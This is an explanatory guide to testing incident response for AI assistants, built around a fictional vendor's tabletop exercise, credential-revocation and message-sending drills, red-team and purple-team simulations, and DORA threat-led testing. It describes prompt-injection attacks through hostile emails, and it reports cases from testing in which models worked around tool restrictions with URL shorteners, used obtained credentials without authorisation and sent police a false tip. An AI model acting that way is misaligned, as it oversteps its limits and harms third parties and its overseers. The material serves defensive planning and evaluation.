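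False reassurance is usually worse than a false alarm because it gives people a reason to stop investigating. Salesloft wrongly reassured customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce, and Cline wrongly reassured Khan about its credentials. Both companies could have limited their statements to what they had checked.

Vendors can avoid much of the trade-off between speed and accuracy by sending updates in stages. In the first message, the vendor separates what it has confirmed from what it suspects. It then timestamps each later message and states what has changed. CISA's guidance recommends sending updates even when there is no news, since silence encourages speculation. The law often provides for staged reporting too. Article 33 of the GDPR allows a controller to supply information in phases, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires an early warning before the full report.

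An update can't undo everything a customer did after the vendor's first message. The customer may already have disconnected the assistant, reported a breach or accused an employee of leaking files. The vendor can reduce this risk by first asking for steps that do little harm if the suspicion proves wrong, such as preserving logs and quarantining an email. If it suspects stolen credentials, it should still ask customers to revoke them at once.

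Corrections should go to everyone who received the original statement, including customers who have since closed their own investigations. The final account should list the corrections again, along with the cause and the repair. If the fictional vendor later finds logs from the missing 15 days showing that a fourth customer's assistant sent out a file, that customer may be one of the 1,860 whose first message mentioned no sign of trouble.

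## Testing the plan with a tabletop exercise

The fictional vendor now has rules for disabling features, preserving logs and warning customers, but nobody has tried to follow them outside working hours. A tabletop exercise is a good first test because it takes only a few hours and nobody touches a live system.

### Choosing the decisions and the players

*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) sets out NIST's recommended method. The guide is 20 years old and was written for ordinary IT plans, but little of the method depends on the technology. CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) describes a similar process in 14 steps, beginning three months before the exercise, though Grance and colleagues think one month is enough for a simple exercise.

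Planners should start with the decisions they want to test. "Can the engineer on call disable message-sending for all 2,000 customers without asking anyone?" is specific enough to score, unlike "Can we handle prompt injection?", and the written plan should answer it. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists nine topics for an organisation's AI incident policy, several of which make good test decisions, such as when to watch an attacker and when to intervene. Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, also recommends having a short-term containment plan before any AI system goes into use, because it can take weeks to find out why a system failed.

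The players should be the people who would make these decisions in a real attack. CISA advises choosing players with the authority to speak for their part of the organisation. Otherwise, players may keep answering that they would have to ask someone else. The planners know what is coming, so they shouldn't play. A facilitator runs the discussion, and at least one data collector takes notes. CISA says one facilitator can handle a single group of 25 to 30 players. The fictional vendor needs only about ten, including the incident commander, the engineer on call, the head of integrations, the support and communications leads, and a lawyer.

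Grance and colleagues recommend that senior managers and operational staff exercise separately first, then together. Starting separately makes sense if the chief executive has never read the plan. But the combined exercise matters more for this vendor, because an engineer, a commander and a communications lead must agree on a shutdown within minutes.

### Writing a scenario that unfolds

Scenarios should be short. Grance and colleagues warn that players given a long, detailed scenario often spend more time picking it apart than working on the exercise's objectives. Players need only a few sentences of background, followed by new facts at set times. CISA's handbook allows the facilitator to give a single player an update. If only the support lead hears about a customer's complaint, for example, the data collector can see how long the complaint takes to reach the incident commander.

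The scenario's early facts should support more than one explanation. Brennen cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before companies sold assistants like the fictional vendor's, so the figure doesn't reliably show how often a strange message today comes from an attack. It is still a good reason not to announce an attack in the scenario's first sentence.

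The consultancy Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) does this well. In its scenario, an AI support agent at a small booking company has changed hotel reservations at 19 customers overnight. All 214 changes carry the ID of one support ticket, whose wording may have tricked the agent. After 45 minutes, the players learn that the model provider has just released an update, which could seem to explain the changes. After an hour, they learn from another log that someone used the agent's credential to export every customer's guest records almost 90 minutes before the ticket existed. The export came from a network address that was not the agent's.

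Players learn from the ground rules that some reports will turn out to be wrong, as in a real incident, but that the narrator will never mislead them. A wrong report, such as an engineer's mistaken theory, tests whether players check evidence, but a narrator who lied would mostly teach them to distrust the exercise.

The data collector should write down the time of each decision, who made it and which facts they had by then. Grance and colleagues advise setting the evaluation criteria before the exercise, so that the collector knows what to look for. Setting them early also stops the planners from adjusting them afterwards to suit the result.

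### The JCDC exercises of 2024

On 13 June 2024, the US government held its first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. The JCDC, CISA's partnership with industry, led the four-hour session at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts took part, according to CISA. They came from the FBI, the National Security Agency, other federal bodies and companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, IBM and Scale AI. CyberScoop (2024) reported that cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the UK, New Zealand and Canada observed.

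Participants in a tabletop exercise worked through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* makes the scenario public, so a vendor can adapt it. Both 2024 exercises focused mostly on cooperation: what companies and governments could tell each other, how companies would respond to a multi-stage incident, and where their plans needed work.

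Scale AI hosted the second exercise, which included critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. The exercise tested a draft of the playbook that CISA published in January 2025. CISA says about 150 specialists took part across the two exercises, so the second was probably larger. Testing the draft before publication was good practice, and a vendor could do the same with its own response plan.

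The main public result is the playbook. CISA's announcements contain no response times or scores, so they don't show how well any company performed. Even a good performance wouldn't have proved much about a company's internal controls. For example, two companies could agree on how to share a suspicious web address even if neither knew who could switch off its own assistant at night.

josephtlucas, who took part in the exercise, praised CISA's handling of it in *Thoughts* and wanted more exercises like it, but called "information sharing" too broad a problem. A single group might contain a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and the company would not want to tell them all the same things. If organisations hold back because sharing seems riskier than it is worth, another channel would not help. josephtlucas suggested asking what information each organisation lacks and what would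 persuade others to provide it.

This criticism applies to the fictional vendor's exercise too. If the facilitator asks whether the vendor would share information with its model provider, everyone will say yes. The facilitator is more likely to expose a problem by asking the lawyer whether the vendor may send the provider a customer's hostile email tonight, with the employee's name still in it.

josephtlucas also doubted that AI security incidents are very different from other cybersecurity incidents, and expected existing procedures to adapt. Much of the vendor's exercise would indeed suit any online service. The parts specific to AI are the uncertainty about why the assistant acted and the difficulty of proving that a repair works.

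### A complete exercise for the fictional vendor

The vendor's exercise runs in real time from 08:00 to 11:30. The scenario is set on a Saturday. Half an hour of discussion follows the exercise, bringing the total to four hours, the same length as the JCDC exercise.

| Time | Facts released | Decision required | Passing answer | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | A customer says three suppliers received odd messages overnight in its employees' names. The employees did not write them. | Is this an incident, and who leads? | Name a lead and a note-taker; preserve the logs before rating the severity | Leave it with support and ask the customer for screenshots |
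| 08:25 | Before sending two of the messages, the assistant had read the same outside email. The vendor has no session for the third message. | What should the vendor stop, and for whom? | Disable message-sending for all 2,000 customers, quarantine the email and list the third message as unexplained | Block the email and announce that the cause is known |
| 08:50 | The customer's mail system shows that the third message came through the assistant's mail connector, from an unfamiliar network address. | Is disabling message-sending enough? | No. Save a list of the connector's credentials and their last uses, then revoke them | Rely on the switch, which does not affect a thief with a copied credential |
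| 09:00 | Only the head of integrations can revoke the credentials for every customer. Her flight lands at 13:00, and her deputy left in the spring. | Who acts, and how? | The incident commander authorises a named person who has access, and customers get instructions for disconnecting the connector | Assume that somebody must have access, or wait for the flight to land |
| 10:15 | A colleague revoked the credentials at 09:10, and the management page shows none active. The customer's mail system has just accepted another forged message. | Has the fix worked? | Withdraw any statement that it has, test the credentials directly and ask customers to disconnect the connector now | Revoke again and trust the same page |
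| 10:40 | A journalist has one of the messages and has heard that thieves copied mail from all 2,000 customers. The deadline is 11:30. | What does the vendor say, and who hears it first? | Tell customers first, then give the journalist the same confirmed facts and say what remains unknown | Reply that there is no evidence of theft, although the logs may not show it |

The third message is the main trap, because by 08:25 the players have a good explanation for the other two and will want it to cover all three. An attack that began with a hostile email may also have exposed a credential. The data collector should note whether anyone keeps asking about the missing session after the team has found the email.

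At 09:00 the facilitator asks the real head of integrations to leave the room. If she stays, she will probably answer questions out of habit, and the team won't find out what only she knows. The players may find that the plan lists no replacement for her, but they can still pass if they promptly say so, the commander takes responsibility, and they look for someone with access.

The failure at 10:15 is modelled on Cline's exposed npm token, which stayed active while a management page showed no active tokens. At the fictional vendor, cached sessions last up to 60 minutes, so the revocation at 09:10 should have taken full effect by 10:10. At 09:30 the players could reasonably have blamed an old session, but the new message means that something else is wrong.

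The players may make a decision that would have prevented the next problem, such as testing the credentials as soon as someone revokes them. The facilitator should record the success and present the next problem anyway. Players tend to accept this if the facilitator explains it at the start.

The facilitator should also make the players write real text. At 09:05 the communications lead gets 20 minutes to write the first notice to customers, using only the facts released so far. Writing an accurate notice is harder than agreeing in discussion that it should be accurate, particularly when a colleague wants to add a sentence about how seriously the company takes security.

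### Scoring what the players did

The vendor sets its targets before the exercise and measures each elapsed time from the release of the relevant facts. The right-hand column shows the results of a hypothetical first attempt.

| Observable result | Target | First attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to name an incident lead whom every player can identify | 10 | 7 |
| Minutes to order the preservation of logs | 15 | 38 |
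| Minutes to order message-sending disabled, once the logs point to the email | 5 | 4 |
| Minutes to name another person who can revoke the credentials | 10 | Nobody named |
| Did anyone order a direct test of the credentials before calling the attack contained? | Yes | No |
| Minutes to finish the first customer notice | 20 | 18 |
| Unsupported statements in that notice | 0 | 1 |
| Did customers hear before the journalist did? | Yes | Yes |
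| Problems that had an owner and a deadline by the end of the session | All | 3 of 4 |

The vendor met four of its nine targets, but that total is misleading because naming a lead three minutes early does not make up for being unable to revoke a credential. The vendor should review each missed target separately and fix the most dangerous failure first.

To score the notice, the data collector compares each sentence with the facts available when the communications lead wrote it. Suppose the notice said the attack was limited to one hostile email, when the players already knew about the third message. That sentence would count as an error. "We suspect a stolen credential" would have been accurate even if the suspicion later proved wrong, because the writer is not penalized for lacking information that nobody had.

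The times cover decisions only, not whether the switch works or whether anyone on duty can find it.

Straight after the exercise, the facilitator holds a short discussion, often called a hot wash, in which players say what went well and what they would change. CISA's sample agenda allows 20 minutes for it. The notes then go into the after-action report, which should give every correction an owner and a deadline. The fictional vendor's most important entry might read:

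> Only one employee can revoke connector credentials for all customers. The head of integrations must give two more engineers that access and put them on the on-call rota within seven days. To close this item, each engineer must revoke a test credential and show that it no longer works.

CISA's schedule is slower. The planners draft the report within three to four weeks, meet to agree on corrections after five or six, and distribute the final version within two weeks of that meeting. Eight weeks may suit an exercise involving several public agencies, but a vendor that discovers a missing deputy should appoint one that week. It can record the correction in the report afterwards.

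### Setting the clock for AI-assisted attacks

CISA's handbook describes a tabletop exercise as stress-free and encourages players to make decisions without time pressure. That format works well for discussing who should have authority over a shutdown, but it is a poor test of whether the team can decide before the attacker has finished, especially as AI makes attackers faster.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have now broken into a much harder network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes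 the target as an enterprise network that had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

AISI had turned off the cyber safeguards that an ordinary user of the models' public version would face. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real attack on a similar network could therefore take longer or fail. The test involved a company network, so it did not measure how quickly a model could take over an assistant.

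Attackers may not have a model this capable, either. In 2025 AISI found that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at cyber tasks. It has since measured smaller gaps, but warns that they do not predict whether downloadable models will match the latest advances.

Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has already seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers are finding and using familiar weaknesses faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. The centre also wants organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

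The fictional vendor can use AISI's fastest run as a demanding setting for its clock. The run took 318 minutes, and in the worst case the vendor needs 110 minutes to revoke credentials. To finish in time, it would have to start within

318 − 110 = 208 minutes

of the attacker getting in. In the exercise, the forged messages went out overnight and the first complaint reached the players at 08:00. If the attacker got in at 02:00, the 208 minutes ran out at 05:28, before any player knew there was a problem. At that speed, the players should assume from the start that the attacker has already reached everything the credential allows, and give more of their attention to finding out what that was.

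Once the team has completed the ordinary exercise, the facilitator can run a faster version. The first three sets of facts could arrive within 15 minutes instead of 50, so that players have to act on one while discussing another. A reworded hostile email could get through five minutes after the team blocks the original. Only the attacker should speed up. The head of integrations still lands at 13:00, a lawyer still needs time to read a contract, and a cached session still lasts up to an hour. Speeding up everything equally would hide the main lesson, that the players' own delays now take up more of the available time.

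### Whether exercises improve the real response

Exercises clearly find problems. If the vendor's players cannot name a second person who can revoke a credential, the vendor has found a gap in its plan and does not need a study to confirm it. It is much harder to show that companies that run exercises contain real attacks faster or lose less data.

The official guidance does not establish whether tabletop exercises improve the response to real incidents. Grance and colleagues call them a cost-effective way to check that a plan is workable, which is a narrower benefit. They base their advice on professional experience, not on results from later incidents. The JCDC exercises produced a playbook, but CISA has not reported whether incidents went better with it than without it.

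Insurers and breach-cost surveys can compare companies that exercise with companies that do not. A difference between the two groups would be easy to misread, because companies that exercise probably also spend more on security. Suppose that companies with a round-the-clock security team contain an attack in 30 hours on average and companies without one take 65, and that exercises make no difference at all. If 70% of the companies that exercise have such a team, compared with 20% of the others, the averages are

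with exercises = 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 65 = 40.5 hours

without exercises = 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 65 = 58 hours

A survey would show that companies with exercises were 17.5 hours faster, even though the security teams caused the whole difference. Researchers can adjust for a security team if they ask about it, but it is harder to adjust for managers who take security seriously. The comparison can also make exercises look less effective than they are, since a company may start running them because it has just had a bad breach.

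Following one team over time avoids some of these problems. If the fictional vendor names a replacement for the head of integrations in 6 minutes at its second exercise, it has improved at something, but if the scenario is the same as the first, the players may only have remembered the answer. So the vendor should change the unreachable person, the connector and the misleading clue each time, but keep the same scoring sheet.

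The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment. Researchers could choose at random which teams hold a tabletop exercise first, then give every team the same unannounced technical drill and compare containment times. If those times typically vary by 40 minutes (one standard deviation) and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 20 minutes, each group needs about

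2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (40 / 20)² ≈ 63 teams

That makes 126 teams in total, far more than one vendor has. An insurer with many policyholders could run such a trial, perhaps by paying for the exercises and having half the companies do them first. The trial would still measure only performance in a drill, because serious attacks are too rare and too varied for most trials to measure directly how the exercises affect the response to them.

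Tabletop exercises are still worthwhile, because it is much better to spend a morning of ten people's time than to discover during an attack that nobody can revoke a credential. But a vendor that says it holds regular exercises gives customers very little evidence of how fast it would respond. The corrections it made after those exercises are better evidence, especially if it tested the corrections.

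### How often to hold one

US federal agencies had to exercise or test their incident response at least once a year when Grance and colleagues wrote their guide. The guide also recommends holding exercises after an organisation changes its structure or updates its plan. CoSAI advises holding them quarterly.

For an AI assistant, a quarterly exercise is closer to the right interval than an annual one. The vendor may change its model, add a connector or lose a key employee at any time. If these changes happen at random, the average wait between a change and the next exercise is 26 weeks with annual exercises and about six and a half with quarterly ones. More frequent exercises help only if the vendor acts on the findings. A vendor that followed CISA's full eight-week reporting schedule would have five weeks left to make corrections before its next quarterly exercise.

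Some exercises can be shorter. In-Q-Tel's role-play sessions last 60 minutes, according to Brennen, and in one of them players respond when a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting faked videos. The fictional vendor could hold one four-hour exercise a year and three one-hour sessions, each testing a single decision. With ten players, a facilitator and a data collector, that would take 84 hours of staff time, compared with 192 for four full exercises, not counting preparation.

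The vendor should add a short session whenever a change casts doubt on an answer from an earlier exercise. For example, before the vendor launches a connector to customers' payment systems, the players could spend an hour deciding who may disconnect it on a Saturday, when some customers will have payments waiting.

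## Testing the controls with technical drills and red teams

In the tabletop exercise, the fictional vendor's players took four minutes to order that message-sending be disabled. Nobody operated the switch, so the players still don't know whether it works or whether it also stops messages a user had already scheduled. Discussion can't confirm that last month's logs exist or that the engineer on call will answer at 3 a.m. It can't confirm that a revoked credential has stopped working either, as Cline found with its missed token.

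An attack on an AI company in July 2026 exposed a gap of this kind. According to SANS, which sells security training, an autonomous AI agent issued about 20,000 commands. The company's systems raised alerts, but at the wrong severity and over a weekend, so nobody on call got a page. SANS now asks security teams how long they would need to replace every credential, and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper".

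### Four drills

A drill needs a start and an end that staff can't change afterwards. The fictional vendor appoints a drill leader, who prepares and times the test but doesn't touch the controls. The engineers know that drills happen but not when.

| Drill | Start | End | Pass condition | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a test connector's credentials | The leader triggers an alert | The last request that succeeds, confirmed by 30 minutes of rejections | Every copy of the credential fails within 30 minutes of the alert | Minutes to answer, to revoke and for open sessions to expire |
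| Disable message-sending for test customers | The engineer on call receives the order | The last test message that gets out, confirmed by 30 minutes of failed attempts | Every route closes within 10 minutes, and other test customers can still send | Minutes to close each route; routes left open |
| Trace a planted message | Investigators receive one copy of it | They hand in a list of affected accounts | The list matches the leader's answer key within two hours | Minutes taken; accounts missed; accounts wrongly listed |
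| Restore an earlier release | The leader declares the current release tampered | The older release passes its checks | The program matches a trusted copy, ordinary tasks work and known attacks fail, all within an hour | Minutes taken; settings or data lost |

For the revocation drill, the leader connects a test customer's assistant to a mailbox of invented mail. The connector must be set up exactly like a real one, because a special test credential might be easier to revoke. The leader keeps a copy of the credential, as a thief would, and runs a script that uses it to request one email every 30 seconds. After the alert, the engineer has to find the credential, save a list of its recent uses and revoke it. The engineer reports when the credential seems to have stopped working, and the script shows whether it has. The script should also use the old credential to ask for a new session, since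 a system may close existing sessions but still open new ones.

The second drill uses ten test customers spread across the vendor's data centres. Each sends harmless messages to an address the vendor owns, using the chat window, the phone app, a scheduled task and the API. Just before the order to disable message-sending, the leader queues a message to see whether it still goes out. The engineer then disables the feature for eight customers and leaves it on for the other two, to check whether the switch affects customers it shouldn't. Afterwards, the engineer turns the feature back on, because that can fail too.

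A drill with ten test customers doesn't show that the switch works for 2,000. Once the drill passes, the vendor could notify all its customers and then disable message-sending for everyone for ten minutes on a quiet Sunday.

To test tracing, the leader plants copies of an email in 40 test mailboxes. The email contains a harmless instruction, such as to add the word "heron" to any summary. The assistant reads the email in 15 of the mailboxes and, in two cases, saves its summary in a shared document that another assistant reads. The leader plants some copies 25 days before the drill, near the 30-day limit of the logs, and rewords others. Investigators must identify who received the email, whose assistants read it and where its text went next. If they find 34 of the 40 copies in 90 minutes and all six missing copies are reworded ones, they were fast enough but their search was too narrow. The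 leader should also plant a copy in every system that keeps separate logs, because Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts in 2026 missed a whole set.

The release drill takes place in an isolated copy of the service. The leader adds a harmless line to the current release, and staff save that version as evidence before restoring the previous one. CoSAI recommends checking performance, safety and compliance before putting a repaired system back into service. An older release may bring back flaws the vendor has since repaired, so staff should run their collected attack cases against it and keep any affected feature disabled. The older release may also be unable to read settings saved by the newer version, or may depend on a model the provider has withdrawn, and staff are unlikely to discover either problem just by discussing the plan.

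### Reporting the results

Since the tabletop exercise, the fictional vendor has let the engineer on call revoke credentials and has limited sessions to 15 minutes. It estimates that revocation should now take at most 30 minutes. Its first five drills took 12, 15, 18, 22 and 190 minutes.

The median is 18 minutes, which looks excellent. The mean is

(12 + 15 + 18 + 22 + 190) / 5 = 51.4 minutes

which is more than twice as long as any of the first four drills and about a quarter of the fifth. Neither figure reveals the problem, but the worst case does. The first four drills took place on weekday afternoons and the fifth at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The engineer answered in six minutes but then found that her emergency access had expired. It took 172 minutes to wake the only manager who could renew it, and the last session expired 12 minutes after that.

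The vendor needs a second person who can renew access and a weekly check that everyone on call still has working access. It should then repeat the drill on a Sunday night, because another fast result on a Tuesday afternoon wouldn't show that it had fixed the problem.

Five drills are also very few. If they were independent and took place under the same conditions, the chance that the true median lies between the fastest and slowest results would be

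1 − 2 × (½)⁵ ≈ 94%

So the vendor could say with 94% confidence only that its median is between 12 and 190 minutes. But the conditions differed, so it should report the daytime and night-time results separately. One night drill shows that a long delay can happen, but not how often. If the access problem occurred on one night in ten, five night drills would miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

A drill in which the credential never stops working has no containment time, so it is easy to leave out of the median. The vendor should instead rank it as slower than every success. With one such failure added to the five results, the median rises from 18 to 20 minutes. That is a small change, so the report must also state that one drill in six failed. A complete report on the first five might read:

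> We ran five unannounced revocation drills, four by day and one by night. Our target was 30 minutes. The median time was 18 minutes and the longest was 190. The credential stopped working in all five drills. The night drill missed the target because an engineer's emergency access had expired. We have corrected this but have not yet repeated the drill.

### When a red team tests the response

Companies use the term "red team" for exercises with very different purposes. In some, testers try many prompts against an assistant and report the ones that expose flaws. These exercises help the people who repair the assistant, but may not involve the people who would respond to an attack.

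In an exercise often called purple teaming, attackers and defenders cooperate. An attacker announces that a hostile email is coming, and the defenders check whether an alert appears. If it doesn't, they adjust the detector and the attacker sends the email again. This can improve detection in an afternoon, but it is a poor test of response time because the defenders know when to look.

An unannounced simulation, known only to a small control group, tests the response. The attackers have a goal, such as getting a marked dummy file out of a test customer's mailbox, and the staff on duty have to notice, investigate and stop them. Kramarz (2026), in *One breach, please, and make no mistakes*, distinguishes penetration tests, which can be loud, from red-team operations, which depend on stealth. Kramarz, of Cisco's Talos, argues that most publicly known attacks by AI agents have so far been loud,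 but expects them to become quieter. A vendor that catches a loud simulation should therefore try a quiet one next.

A red team's list of successful prompts doesn't include what the defenders did, so nobody can calculate a detection or containment time from it. Suppose 37 of a red team's 400 prompts make the assistant send out a dummy file. At one vendor, an alert wakes an engineer after the first success and she disables message-sending 25 minutes later, so the testers have to continue on an isolated copy. At another, nobody notices for three weeks. Both vendors could receive the same list of 37 prompts.

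To measure those times, both sides need to keep logs with synchronised clocks. Suppose the first file leaves at 10:00, an alert appears at 10:20 and an engineer opens it at 11:05. The incident commander declares an incident at 11:30, and the attackers' last successful request is at 12:10. Containment takes 130 minutes. The longest delay is the 45 minutes before the engineer opens the alert, so a louder pager would help more than a faster detector.

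The control group also needs a plan in case nobody detects the simulation. After an agreed period, it could give the defenders one clue at a time and record how many they need. This still counts as a detection failure, but the vendor can go on to test containment.

Defenders may also respond so thoroughly that they suspend the assistant for all 2,000 customers or report a breach that never happened. The control group should see every outgoing notice before it leaves the company and be ready to reveal the exercise. It also needs the attackers' log, because a real attack could begin during the simulation. If the defenders find activity that isn't in that log, it should be treated as real.

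### Threat-led tests under EU financial rules

Under DORA, the EU already requires some financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team imitates attackers who might plausibly target the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) covers which firms must do this and how each phase works. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) provides a matching method and specifies tests on live production systems.

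Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks, and firms must repeat the whole test at least every three years, according to the summary *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*. The ECB (2025) says in its guide for large banks that it may change that interval. The attacks are covert and follow three scenarios the authority has approved, according to TRECCERT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA Is Now in Effect*.

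Unlike a list of successful prompts, the last phase provides both sides' accounts of the attack. The attackers write a report that includes a timeline, and the defenders write their own. The two sides then use both reports to replay the attack together. They also hold a purple-teaming exercise, which the ECB made mandatory when it aligned its framework with DORA, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*.

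Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the defenders write their report after seeing at least a draft of the attackers' report. This helps them search for activity they missed, but it also makes it hard to remember what they noticed on their own. The fictional vendor could have its defenders hand in their original notes before they read the attackers' account.

The duty applies to designated financial firms, so most assistant vendors will never have to run such a test of their own. The full version would also be too infrequent for them, because a vendor that updates its model every month would make 36 updates in the three years between tests. It would do better to run a two-week covert simulation every year and the shorter drills every month. It could still copy the full version's secrecy, use of live systems and two timelines.

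### Keeping an exercise from becoming an incident

Live exercises can do real harm, so the fictional vendor runs its drills on test accounts that contain only invented people and files. At worst, a planted email can cause a test assistant to send a marked dummy file to an address the vendor owns. Afterwards, staff delete the email and clear the test assistants' memory so that none of them acts on the planted instruction later.

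If an exercise affects other companies, the vendor needs their consent as well as that of its own managers. A red team's prompts may look like abuse to the model provider, which could suspend the vendor's account and cut off all 2,000 customers. The vendor should agree with the model provider, the cloud provider and the owner of any connected system on dates, methods and an emergency contact. A customer that volunteers to take part can consent for its own systems but not for its suppliers'.

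The abort rules should be simple enough to apply without a meeting. The exercise stops if the assistant contacts an address outside the agreed list, if a real customer's data appears or if a real incident begins. One person's only job is to watch for these events, and that person can stop the exercise without asking permission. They should test the stop control before the exercise starts.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 strongly supports isolating the network as well. In the cybersecurity tests that led to unauthorised access, the models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. Fortune (2026) reports that a software package from one test was public for about an hour and that 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then obtained and used. None of the affected organisations detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them.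 In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic's account of 9 October concerns less dramatic cases, which makes it more relevant to ordinary assistants. The Korean summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) explains that the cases described in detail came from tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and data collection. In most of them, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool, though a block on the network itself would have been harder to avoid.

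Instructions had gaps too. Before Claude sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic thinks clearer boundaries might have prevented some of the failures, but also points out that users give models ambiguous tasks every day.

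Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, whereas its August guidance made isolation the default only for cybersecurity tests. Tests without internet access reveal less about how a model behaves on real websites.

The fictional vendor's second drill deliberately creates the same pressure to find a workaround by giving the assistant a message to send and blocking it from sending it. The assistant might instead share a document or create a calendar invitation, and either could email somebody automatically. Anthropic advises testers to confirm that a task is possible, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't. The vendor can't follow that advice in a drill designed to block the task, so it has even more reason to control where the test accounts can connect.

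Anthropic's guidance also recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no access. If the claim is wrong, the model may mistake real systems for part of the simulation. A monitor that has been given the limits should end the run when the model crosses them. Anthropic's own monitor blocks the action before it happens, which matters because an assistant can send a message faster than a person can press a stop button. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI is adding similar blocking and tighter network controls to its cyber tests. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

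Some drills don't work in complete isolation, because an isolated copy can't show whether the production logs exist or the real pager rings. The fictional vendor can run the first three drills in production, as long as the network lets the test accounts reach only the model, the test mailboxes and the vendor's own receiving address. Drills with tampered releases or AI-driven attackers belong in a sealed copy. Before every run, someone should try to open an outside website from the test environment and call off the drill if it loads.

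## What vendors have disclosed about their drills

The fictional vendor's customers never see its drills, so they have to judge its preparation from what it tells them. Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies took part in the JCDC tabletop exercises of 2024, so some vendors have rehearsed a simulated incident involving AI at least once. There is much less evidence about drills inside individual companies.

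The most direct disclosures come from company surveys for the 2026 edition and both 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Only Z.ai, a Chinese model developer, reported a full live drill. It did not describe the scenario or the result, and the question was about AI safety emergencies in general. None of the survey answers shows that a company has rehearsed its response to an attack on a customer's assistant.

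### Ranking the evidence

Disclosures about drills range from a sentence in a policy to a test that the customer watches. They are ordered in the table from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | The company has promised exercises or says it has a plan | Whether anyone has carried out the promise |
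| Survey answer | The company claims a specific practice within a specific period | Whether the claim is accurate, and how the exercise went |
| Auditor's finding | An outsider has checked records of the exercise | Whether it involved the assistant, and how well staff performed |
| Published after-action report | The scenario, the times, the failures and the corrections | What the vendor left out, and whether other exercises went worse |
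| Drill the customer observed | A control worked in front of a witness | Whether it would work at night, or for every customer |

The order is only a rough guide. A vendor that publishes a 190-minute failure and explains its cause tells customers more than an auditor who confirms that an exercise took place. An observed drill can also mislead if the vendor chose the date and put its best engineers on duty.

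General statements rank lowest partly because companies can withdraw them. The institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. It also found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct, and called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Those findings concern much larger promises than a drill, but a promised drill is at least as hard for outsiders to check.

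### What the survey asked

The institute asked companies which of five emergency-response measures they had in place. Companies could tick any number or write their own answer.

| Measure | Use in an attack on an assistant | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year | Withdraws a tampered or faulty model | Hostile emails that also work on the older model |
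| Restrict specific capabilities worldwide, such as web browsing, tested in the past year | Could stop an assistant from sending messages | Direct use of stolen connector credentials |
| Hold at least one full live drill or simulation in the past year | Depends on the scenario | Which controls staff used, and how long they took |
| Have a written plan with a threshold for action, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster | Puts someone with authority on duty at night | Whether that person can reach the controls |
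| Have a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about risks such as biological or cyber threats | Speeds up reports of the most serious attacks | Contact with customers |

The five measures overlap with two of the fictional vendor's four drills, disabling a feature and restoring an earlier release. They do not include revoking connector credentials or tracing a hostile message to the customers who received it. A company could have all five in place and still be unable to tell customers whether an attacker had read their mail.

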